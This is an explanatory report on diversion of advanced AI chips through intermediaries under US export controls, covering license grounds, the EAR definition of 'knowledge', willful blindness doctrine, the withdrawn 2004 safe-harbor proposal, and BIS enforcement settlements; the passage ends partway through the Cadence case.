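# Diversion of advanced AI chips through intermediaries, and the export-control standard of "knowledge"

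## What is controlled, who handles the chips, and who enforces the rules

The United States restricts the sale abroad of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers. Anyone sending such a chip to China or certain other destinations needs a BIS license, which is permission for that particular shipment. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip, without the required license, to a user, place or use that needs one. It commonly happens through intermediaries, as when a company in a country with looser rules orders servers containing the chips and someone else ends up with them.

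Several of the license requirements depend on the seller's "knowledge", which under the EAR can mean much less than certainty. What a seller could have known depends on its place in a long chain of firms.

### The path of a chip

Nvidia designs the H200, a processor for data centers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it under contract, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry or a separate packaging company then joins the processor to its memory and tests the result. Server makers buy the processors and build them into servers, often eight to a server. They sell directly to the largest cloud companies and reach smaller buyers through distributors and resellers. A freight forwarder books the transport and usually handles the customs paperwork. The servers go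 to a data center, whose operator may own them or only rent floor space and electricity to their owner. The owner can also rent out computing time to cloud customers, who never handle the hardware.

Nvidia knows its server makers and often knows the big customers behind their orders, but it knows less after the first resale. A distributor knows its own customer, while Nvidia and the server maker depend on the name the distributor gives them, and a reseller that has bought the machines outright can sell them again. The freight forwarder has addresses, weights and a declared description of the goods, which don't show why the buyer wants them. If the delivery address is a warehouse, even an accurate shipping record doesn't identify who will install the servers.

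After delivery, the seller learns nothing about where the chips go or who uses them unless it has arranged to. The new owner can move the servers to another building or country. When the owner rents out computing time, no hardware moves, so the only record of who is using the chips is in the data center's customer accounts, and the name on an account may belong to a company working for someone else.

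Foundries know which company placed the order for a design but may not know who is behind that company. To address this, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways they can show this. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), points out that chip designers with headquarters in Israel, among other countries, can no longer qualify for "authorized" status and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

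### Export, reexport and transfer

The EAR divide the movement of goods into three legal events, each of which can need its own license. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the end user or end use within a single foreign country. If a US company ships servers to a buyer in Singapore, which forwards them to a firm in Malaysia, which hands them to another firm there, the three steps are an export, a reexport and a transfer. The transfer needs a license check just as the export does, even though the servers don't cross a border. A training presentation by the industry association SEMI (2026) also defines a "deemed export" as disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. This matters more for chip designs than for finished servers.

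The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to chips made abroad when their production or design has a sufficient link to US technology. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS widened this rule in January 2025 to cover the relevant chips wherever in the world they are produced. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur can therefore break American export law by selling a server that was assembled in Asia with a chip made in Taiwan and has never been in the United States.

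### Which chips need a license, and when

The EAR measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. The regulation's formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where a MacTOPS is a trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second and the 2 counts the two operations in each step. Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800.

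A chip with a TPP below 4,800 can still need a license if it has a high performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could avoid the 4,800 threshold by selling several small chips in place of one large one. Another category covers somewhat weaker chips.

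Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090 of the control list, and the computers that contain them are in 4A090. These code numbers appear often in export paperwork. The controls also cover related items under other entries, and the associated software and technology (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Whether the sale of a listed chip needs a license can depend on where the chip is going, who will have it, or what they will do with it.

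The simplest ground for requiring a license is the chips' destination. The requirement covers shipments to China (including Hong Kong), Macau and most other countries in three of the EAR's country groups, including Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2026 it has also covered five countries that BIS considers diversion risks, including Malaysia and Singapore.

A sale can need a license because of its end user, wherever in the world that end user is. If a buyer in Ireland or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, the sale needs a license as though the chips were going to China. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names parties to whom exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. The end-user ground is the most vulnerable of the three to deception, because a shell company, one with little or no real business, can hide who owns the buyer.

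The ownership test covers chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS believes this has always included sales in which a Chinese company was the indirect purchaser or the main remote user of the machines. BIS has invited companies that read the test more narrowly to disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster call BIS's account of how the law applied to past data center projects contestable. The dispute matters to anyone who sold into Southeast Asia before November 2026.

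The remaining basis for requiring a license is end use. Sales for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence need a license even when the destination would not require one. In May 2025 BIS warned that this could apply to chips for training AI models on behalf of Chinese companies, if the seller knew the model would serve such purposes. A control added in November 2026 covers data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

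A sale that clears one ground for requiring a license may still need a license on another. For example, some buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) may now receive chips without a license, but Covington stresses that a sale to a Chinese-owned company there still requires one.

### How the controls developed

BIS introduced the first controls on October 7, 2022. It later described their purpose as limiting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips important for military advantage. Whether a chip was covered depended on both its computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for the Chinese market with the same computing power but slower connections.

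In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test, added performance density, and extended the license requirement to companies outside China with Chinese headquarters or parents. The changes took effect on November 17. They did not settle whether a Chinese company, which could not lawfully buy the chips, could rent time on them in somebody else's data center, and many companies thought it could. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this to the sudden appearance of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips, and adds that some of those chips were probably also diverted to China.

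The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide for the strongest chips, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of some AI models. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told BIS's enforcement staff to ignore it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Covington, BIS applied the older list of destinations during that time, so a seller who read the printed rule would have found a worldwide requirement that BIS was not enforcing.

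The next two changes loosened the controls. In January 2026 BIS opened a route for selling the H200 and similar chips to China. In July it moved the UAE into a more favorable country group and allowed the UAE government, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight US companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, to receive advanced chips there without a license. The approvals for G42 and Core42 lapse on April 6, 2027 unless the two become US companies by then. Other buyers in the UAE still need a license, but their applications receive a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

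BIS tightened the rules again on November 19, 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. This rule added the five countries and the data center control, and it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS kept one important piece of the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The new rule is an "interim final rule", so it is already binding while BIS takes comments on it until January 19, 2027.

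The November text uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", following an executive order of September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to use the new terms in official documents but does not require them to change older regulations, as the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* shows. BIS therefore calls the same hardware "AI commodities" in January 2026 and "SI semiconductors" in November. The new name does not affect which chips are controlled.

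### Which sales to China are lawful

Chips below the performance thresholds can generally go to China without an advanced-chip license, unless the buyer or the use raises a separate problem. Every sale above the thresholds needs a license, and for most chips BIS applies a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, contains the exception. BIS considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

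The applicant must certify that several conditions are met. To protect American customers, the sale must not delay any US order or take foundry capacity away from chips for US users, and the total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. The chips may not go to military or weapons users or to parties on the Entity List, even by remote access. The Chinese customer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers, and the applicant must list any intended cloud users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from each shipment, on US soil, to confirm that the chips perform as the application described.

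The laboratory can establish what the chips are. To determine who will use them, BIS relies largely on statements that the exporter collects from the buyer. BIS reserves the right to verify those statements by any method it chooses.

This route covers only exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. Reexports to China from a third country, transfers inside China, and sales to the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company remain under the presumption of denial. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, might therefore get H200s for a site in China but be refused the same chips for one in Thailand. An investigator who finds an H200 in a Chinese data center needs to know its license and shipping route to tell whether it arrived lawfully.

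Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. Beijing moved more slowly, and the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came only in August 2026, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped but gave no reason. According to AsiaOne, around 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. The EAR already treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Chinese policy is holding the chips there.

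As of early December 2026, then, a licensed H200 sale to China is legally possible, but Nvidia is not making any.

### Who enforces the rules

BIS writes the regulations, decides license applications together with other agencies, investigates through its Office of Export Enforcement, and imposes civil penalties. It does not always write the rules alone. The announcement of the November rule in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

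The Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations of the export rules. It must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the rules willfully, and a conviction can mean prison. BIS can bring civil cases without proving willfulness, but it cannot imprison anyone. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, investigates smuggling and other cross-border crimes. Its agents can make arrests, but they leave prosecution to the Justice Department.

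The agencies often investigate the same conduct. BIS's Boston office and Homeland Security Investigations together investigated Applied Materials, a maker of chip manufacturing equipment, over shipments to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Applied Materials settled with BIS in February 2026 for about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design software, agreed to pay BIS a $95 million penalty over its exports to China and reached a parallel agreement with the Justice Department that included $45 million in forfeitures.

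These outcomes carry different weight as evidence. An indictment is an accusation that the defendant may still defeat at trial. A guilty plea is an admission in court. A settlement with BIS closes a civil case on agreed terms, which may or may not include an admission. In its settlement, Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred controlled technology. A finding comes from a judge, a jury or an agency official who has weighed the evidence, and few chip cases reach a finding.

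## What counts as knowing that a chip will be diverted

When an advanced AI chip turns up in China without a license, the company that first sold it may have broken no rule, may owe the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) millions of dollars, or may have committed a crime. Which of these applies often depends on what the company's staff knew when the chip left, and on what counts as knowledge under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

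### The definition, phrase by phrase

Section 772.1 of the EAR, in BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, defines "knowledge" for all of the regulations except the part on foreign boycotts. The definition also covers "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe". It refers to knowledge of a "circumstance", which for a chip seller might be that the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, or that the buyer will send the servers there after delivery.

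The definition of knowledge starts with "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists". A sales manager has positive knowledge after reading an email in which the buyer says the chips will be installed in a data center in Shenzhen.

Knowledge also covers a future circumstance that is "substantially certain to occur", since nobody can strictly know what a buyer will do next month. If a customer has forwarded each of its last five orders to Shenzhen and has booked the same route for the sixth, the seller can be substantially certain that the sixth will go there too.

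Most diversion disputes are about the next phrase, "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". A competent front company doesn't send incriminating emails, so the seller has only clues. "Awareness" refers to the seller's own state of mind, so a careless seller who noticed nothing was not aware, even if the clues would have made someone else suspicious. The EAR do not set a numerical threshold for "high probability", so they leave open whether 51% is enough.

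In many areas of law, people have "reason to know" a fact if a sensible person with the same information would have inferred it, even if they didn't infer it themselves. The EAR define "reason to know" together with "know", so BIS can argue that the test is what the exporter should have concluded. The exporter can answer that the definition still requires awareness.

BIS can seldom observe awareness directly, so the definition allows it to infer awareness from evidence of two kinds of behavior. One is "the conscious disregard of facts known to a person", as when an engineer reports that the building at the delivery address doesn't have enough electricity to run the servers and the manager ships them anyway. The other is "willful avoidance of facts", as when the manager, expecting bad news, tells the engineer not to look into the building.

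Neither the definition nor the list of violations explains when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. Export Law Blog pointed this out when BIS charged the manufacturer Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports, for which one employee had already received a 42-month prison sentence. In its guidance to exporters, BIS partly answers the question by warning that a firm can be liable on the basis of what one employee knew. A clue that reaches only a support engineer may therefore count against the whole company.

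### Where the rules depend on knowledge

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports to certain end users and for certain end uses. Some of these restrictions apply regardless of what the seller knows, so a seller that ships to a company on the Entity List has broken the rule even if it forgot to check the list. Others, including the controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, apply only if the seller knows of the forbidden use or user.

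The rule on Chinese-owned buyers outside China originally depended on the seller's knowledge. BIS added it to section 744.23 in November 2023, requiring a license if the seller had knowledge that the chips were for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the requirement still applied to subsidiaries abroad. BIS was responding to confusion that followed its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

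The data center control of November 2026, in section 744.24, also depends on knowledge. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 Nvidia H100s) to or for such companies. BIS expects a seller that denies knowing this to keep records of how the data center checks its own customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

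Lawyers differ on the effect of a data center's refusal to answer. National Law Review treats the refusal as a red flag, a warning sign that the seller must resolve before it ships. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and tells sellers that they "are presumed to know of a prohibited end use". A seller with other evidence about the data center's customers could use that evidence to resolve a red flag, but under a presumption the seller would have to disprove a violation.

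BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular sale needs a license. The company then needs one even if it thinks diversion is unlikely. If the goods are already on their way, the company may not continue the shipment until it has the license.

### General Prohibition Ten

The last of the EAR's ten general prohibitions covers items involved in a violation, and section 764.2(e) restates it as an offense. Nobody may buy, sell, store, use, finance, transport, forward or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The section also prohibits concealing or lending the item, and negotiating to help with any of these dealings.

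The prohibition therefore applies to companies that never exported anything. A bank that finances a purchase or a data center that hosts the servers can violate it. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, which applies the same prohibition to goods in Libya, states that the prohibition also binds people outside the United States.

A seller can also acquire the required knowledge after the sale. Suppose a server maker sells machines to a firm in Taiwan, and a year later an engineer in Shenzhen asks its support desk for a spare part, quoting the serial number of one of them. If the machine went to China without a license, whoever moved it committed that violation. But once the support desk recognizes from the serial number that the machine was diverted, the server maker would commit a new violation by sending the part. Someone who discovers a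 diversion can ask BIS for permission to continue dealing with the item.

In May 2025 BIS applied General Prohibition Ten to chips that Chinese companies had designed, and its guidance named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that the production of certain advanced Chinese chips had probably relied on US technology, so there was "a high probability" that somebody had needed a BIS license to make them. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'-Based Enforcement* (2025) concludes that data centers would have to stop using the chips until they had confirmation of a license. The usual license exceptions do not help, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), because General Prohibition Ten requires its own waiver.

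To meet the definition, BIS normally has to find evidence of awareness in a company's files, but here it stated the probability in published guidance. An operator who has read the guidance can dispute BIS's reasoning about how Huawei made the chips, but would struggle to claim ignorance of the risk.

### Three levels of liability

The broadest violation, in section 764.2(a), is doing something that the EAR prohibit without a license. The section's text doesn't mention the violator's state of mind. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court in Washington accepted that Commerce could impose civil penalties under the export rules of that time on a strict liability basis, meaning without proving that the exporter knew of the violation.

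Strict liability matters most where the destination alone creates the license requirement. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), that was the case for advanced AI chips in about 40 countries even before the five additions of November 2026. A company that ships servers to Malaysia without a license, honestly believing it doesn't need one, commits a violation regardless of what the buyer later does with them, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for recipients with US headquarters.

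The next level covers violations that depend on knowledge, including those under General Prohibition Ten and the knowledge-based restrictions in part 744. In a contested case, BIS must show that the seller more likely than not had knowledge, which is the ordinary civil standard of proof. This standard is separate from how probable diversion must have looked to the seller. BIS needs to show only that the seller was more likely than not aware of a *high* probability of diversion.

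Criminal liability has the highest standard. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. 4819, makes it a crime to "willfully" violate the rules, or to willfully attempt or conspire to do so. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that acting willfully generally means knowing that one's conduct is unlawful, though not necessarily which law it breaks. A seller who knew that servers were going to China but sincerely believed the sale was legal had "knowledge" under the EAR and could face a civil penalty, but did not act willfully.

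The statute sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce adjusts the dollar figure for inflation, and it rose to $374,474 in January 2025. For AI servers, twice the value is nearly always the higher figure. The cap applies to each violation, according to BIS's *Sanctions*, and BIS can charge several violations over one shipment. BIS can also revoke licenses and deny a company its export privileges, which may be worse than the fine for a chip seller.

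Knowledge doesn't change the maximum civil penalty, but it usually affects how much BIS demands. Under BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, the Office of Export Enforcement considers whether a violation was willful or reckless and how much the company, especially its managers, knew about it.

Each criminal violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors often add charges under other laws. The smuggling statute, 18 U.S.C. 554, carries up to ten years and covers people who knowingly send goods out of the United States contrary to law.

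### Willful blindness in criminal law

Criminal courts have long faced a similar problem with defendants who deliberately avoided learning what they were doing. They developed the doctrine of willful blindness, which lets a jury treat such defendants as having known. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine's requirements in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011).

SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where the fryers carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any US patents but didn't tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold the fryers to American retailers.

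The question was whether Pentalpha knew that it was leading others to infringe a patent. The Court held that willful blindness was enough. Under its test, a defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Recklessness, which means going ahead despite knowing of a substantial risk, is not enough. Pentalpha lost because it had withheld from its lawyer the one fact that would have led him to the patent. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that courts should not substitute it for knowledge.

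The EAR definition and the Supreme Court's test both use the phrase "high probability", but the EAR definition is easier to meet. The Supreme Court's test requires a deliberate step to avoid learning more. Under the EAR, a seller who has the facts and ignores them can have knowledge without taking such a step.

Another difference concerns honest belief. Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* traces the phrase "high probability" to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, which has used it since 1988. The EAR adopted it in 1996. The paper describes the two definitions as the same, but the bribery law makes an exception for a person who actually believes that the circumstance does not exist, and the EAR definition does not. An exporter could still argue that nobody can be aware of a high probability of something they believe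 to be false, but would have to win that argument, which a defendant under the bribery law does not need to make.

Carlson and Huneke expect BIS to use the phrase as bribery prosecutors have, by assembling circumstantial evidence. They cite *United States v. Kozeny* (2011), a case about an American investor in the privatization of a state company in the former Soviet Union. The evidence was that he knew corruption was pervasive there and especially common in privatizations, had seen press reports of his partner's past dealings, and put shell companies between himself and that partner. Together these facts were enough for a jury, although none of them alone proves that he knew of a bribe.

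### One shipment, four sellers

Suppose a US company sells $3 million worth of servers containing advanced AI chips to a buyer in Japan, which is not on the list of destinations that need a license. The buyer says it will run the servers itself, then sends them to a company in China without a license. The buyer has violated the EAR in every version of this example, and only the seller's conduct varies.

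| The seller | Civil exposure | Criminal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Is deceived despite checks.** It verified the buyer's owners and site, and forged documents answered its questions. | Usually none, because it had no knowledge of the reexport. BIS could still argue that the true destination was China from the start, which would make the missing license a strict-liability violation. | None. |
| **Ignores warning signs.** Its engineer reported that the buyer had no data center, and the sales manager shipped anyway. | BIS can infer knowledge from conscious disregard. It can charge the unlicensed export and, separately, acting with knowledge, at up to $6 million each, and deny export privileges. | Possible, but harder to prove. Ignoring a known risk is recklessness, and prosecutors must show that the manager knew where the servers were going and that this was illegal. |
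| **Avoids asking.** The manager suspected China and told staff not to ask about the installation site. | The same charges and maximums, with knowledge inferred from willful avoidance. | Serious. Willful blindness can take the place of knowing the destination. Prosecutors must still prove that the manager knew the conduct was unlawful. |
| **Knows.** The buyer told the manager that the servers were for a Chinese company. | The same maximums, with BIS likely to seek a penalty near the top and a denial of export privileges. | Up to 20 years in prison for the manager and a $1 million fine per violation, if the manager also knew the sale was illegal. |

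BIS's argument against the deceived seller rests on a rule that an export passing through one country on the way to another counts as an export to the final destination. That argument is much weaker if the seller can show that the sale to Japan was genuine and that the buyer alone decided to send the servers on.

The deceived seller would be worse off if the buyer were in Singapore. Most sales there now need a license, so a seller that shipped without one would be liable however careful its checks had been. If it had obtained a license and the buyer had then diverted the servers, the deceived seller would again be protected, provided it had told BIS the truth and kept to the license's conditions.

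The table also shows why the manager who ignored the engineer and the manager who ordered staff not to ask can face the same civil case but different criminal ones. Both kinds of conduct are evidence of awareness under the EAR, but only the order not to ask fits the *Global-Tech* test used in criminal trials.

### The 2004 proposal

In October 2004, BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* proposed to replace "high probability" in the definition of knowledge with "more likely than not" and to add a "reasonable person" standard. A company would have been treated as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its situation, considering the circumstances, would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not.

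Two smaller changes would also have broadened the definition. BIS wanted to make clear that conscious disregard and willful avoidance were only examples of how it could infer knowledge. It also wanted to drop the words "known to a person" after "conscious disregard of facts", because they made the definition circular. Under the full proposal, BIS could have found that a company had knowledge even if nobody there had concluded that a chip would be diverted. The new definition would not have applied to criminal liability.

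BIS denied that this would demand more of exporters. In its experience, companies already treated anything more likely than not as highly probable. It argued that businesspeople make quick decisions, and that someone with reason to suspect a forbidden use either applies for a license or drops the sale, whatever the rule's exact wording. "More likely than not" was also a familiar legal phrase, so exporters would need less legal advice. BIS counted 149 entities that had applied in 2003 for licenses triggered by knowledge, of which as many as 106 might have been small, and predicted minimal costs for them.

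In exchange, exporters would get a safe harbor, a procedure that protected them from later accusations of knowledge. An exporter would determine whether the item and destination needed a license, check the parties against the government's lists, and look for red flags. Before shipping, it would report to BIS every red flag it had found and how it had resolved each one. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. If BIS agreed with the exporter or said it would not respond, the exporter could ship and rely on the safe harbor.

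The protection did not cover an exporter that actually knew of the problem or had left something important out of its report. Silence from BIS didn't count as agreement until the exporter had telephoned to confirm that no answer was coming. The exporter also couldn't apply for a license for the same transaction while BIS was considering the report.

BIS received eighteen comments, nine of them from associations. Its *Record of Comments* lists Boeing, Sun Microsystems, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the American Bar Association's international law section among the commenters. The most common objection was that BIS was changing the substance of the definition while calling it a clarification. Commenters also complained that BIS had not explained why any change was needed. Some thought the longer list of red flags, up from 12 to 23, gave too little guidance on when each one applied.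 The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy wanted a proper study of the effect on small companies (*Advocacy Urges Commerce to Analyze Impacts on Small Exporters*, 2004).

BIS had offered the safe harbor as a benefit to exporters, but several commenters predicted that hardly anyone would use it, and some said that applying for a license would be simpler and probably faster.

BIS withdrew the whole proposal on October 18, 2006. It explained in its Federal Register notice (2006) that the proposal would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective. Burns (2006), in *BIS Admits That Safe Harbor Was a Shipwreck*, read this as a barely disguised admission that BIS would have taken too long to clear red flags for the procedure to be worth using.

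The withdrawal left the meaning of "high probability" unsettled. BIS had stated publicly that the phrase already meant "more likely than not" in practice, and most of the industry had replied that it required more than that. BIS did not say in its notice which side was right. A company considering a sale with a 60% chance of diversion still has no official answer on whether that counts as knowledge, though BIS's view in 2004 suggests that shipping would be unwise.

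### Is the standard too vague?

Exporters' main worry about the present definition is that BIS will judge their sales in hindsight. By the time BIS looks at a sale, the chips are in China, and the clues in the seller's file look much stronger than they did at the time of the sale. Carlson and Huneke, who advise companies on compliance, warn that US authorities will judge past conduct by today's national security concerns, "fairly or not". They also list eight official documents, most of them from 2022 and 2023, that describe signs of evasion, and they expect BIS to cite such documents as evidence of what exporters must have been aware of.

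A made-up example shows how large the effect of hindsight can be. Suppose 20 of a seller's 1,000 orders from new resellers will end in diversion, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the diverted orders and 10% of the honest ones. The sign will appear in 16 diverted orders and 98 honest ones, so an order that shows it has only a 14% chance of being diverted, which is not a high probability. But an investigator who starts from a diverted order will probably find the sign in the file, and it will look like something the seller ignored.

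If such signs occur independently, an order with two of them has a 57% chance of being diverted, and an order with three has a 91% chance. The 2004 dispute over wording would matter for the order with two signs, where diversion is more likely than not but the probability is hardly high. A seller who ships an order with three unexplained signs is in trouble under either wording, and has little reason to complain that the standard is vague.

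The complaint is stronger where the law itself was unclear, as in the dispute over whether BIS's 2023 rule already covered rented computing time. National Law Review describes BIS's reading as retroactive. A seller who knew that a Malaysian data center served Chinese customers, but thought this was allowed, can't use the definition of knowledge as a defense, because it concerns what the seller knew about the sale and not what it understood about the law. Misunderstanding the law would help mainly against a criminal charge.

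The usual objection to a fixed threshold is that it would reward ignorance. If sellers were liable only for what they positively knew, their safest policy would be to ask nothing, and front companies would seek out sellers with that policy. This objection is strong against a rule of actual knowledge but weaker against a numerical threshold like the one BIS proposed, which kept willful avoidance as a ground for inferring knowledge, so a seller could not have escaped liability by refusing to look.

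Under the present definition, a seller who is merely disorganized and never connects the clues in its own files does not have knowledge, because it is not aware of a high probability of diversion. This kind of ignorance would have been punishable under the 2004 version. BIS could try to prove that the disorganization was deliberate, but negligence alone is not enough.

BIS has since addressed this gap by writing specific duties for situations where companies would benefit most from not knowing. These include the presumption in its January 2025 rule for chip foundries, which BIS presented as a response to public requests for more due diligence procedures, and the record-keeping that the November 2026 rule expects of sellers to data centers. Both rules reduce uncertainty by specifying what information companies should collect, but they also make it harder for a company that fails to collect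 it to plead ignorance.

For an ordinary resale, where no such list of duties exists, an exporter who can't resolve a doubt can apply for a license, the option commenters preferred in 2004. That leaves the decision to BIS, provided that the application is truthful and complete. The EAR set a 90-day limit for resolving an application, but that period can be paused while agencies wait for information, and a buyer in a hurry may go to a seller who has fewer doubts.

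## How regulators have applied the knowledge standard to companies

BIS settles most of its corporate cases, so judges rarely decide what a company knew. The best evidence of how BIS applies the definition of knowledge is in the charging letters and orders it publishes with its settlements. Four settlements since August 2024 are especially useful. The companies sold electronic parts, chip design tools, chipmaking machines and sensors rather than finished AI chips, nearly always to Chinese organizations on the Entity List. The same definition and list of violations apply to sellers of AI chips.

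| Company and date | What it sold | Value of the goods | What BIS charged | BIS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TE Connectivity, August 2024 | Wires, connectors, sensors | $1.7 million | 54 violations with knowledge, 25 strict liability | $5.8 million |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip design software, hardware and designs | $45.3 million | 58 with knowledge, 3 strict liability | $95.3 million |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Chipmaking machines | $126.3 million | 56, none alleging knowledge | $252.5 million |
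| Bosch, June 2026 | Sensors and car software | $72.4 million | 109 strict liability | $36.2 million |

BIS imposed the largest penalty on Applied Materials, although it did not charge the company with knowledge.

### What a Chinese sales office knew

Some connectors and sensors made by TE Connectivity went to Chinese military research institutes. According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter*, a sales director in China told staff in 2012 to refer to certain customers by number so that U.S. compliance staff would not recognize them. Distributors put other companies' names on the end-use certificates, the forms on which a buyer declares who will use the goods. Sometimes a distributor named the real customer in a price inquiry, so the salespeople could see who it was. BIS charged all 54 of the China office's sales as violations with knowledge.

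Another TE office sold wind-tunnel pressure scanners through a Hong Kong distributor to a Chinese aerodynamics center on the Entity List. The distributor hid the center's name and arranged for TE's account manager to meet its staff in hotels instead of at the center. The distributor eventually exposed the deception by mistake in an email and asked two TE employees to help cover it up, but one of them reported it. BIS wrote that TE "should have known" who the customer was, because the center's name appeared in reports that distributors had sent to TE's sales staff. BIS still charged these 23 sales as strict-liability violations. It charged two sales to a university on the Entity List the same way. TE's screening had missed the university because the distributor's spelling of its name matched none of the four on the list.

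BIS therefore seems to have reserved the knowledge charge for the office whose employees took part in the deception. Because the case was settled, though, the choice of charges may also reflect what TE would accept. BIS (2024) described the settlement as resolving "alleged violations", and the charging letter gives only BIS's account.

The Cadence case was much larger, and Cadence admitted the conduct that BIS alleged. Cadence sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for using American parts in its TianHe supercomputers, which BIS linked to nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which BIS did not list as an alias of the university until June 2022. Checking CSCC's name against the Entity List would have found no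 match at the time of the sales, so the case depended on what Cadence's employees knew about CSCC.

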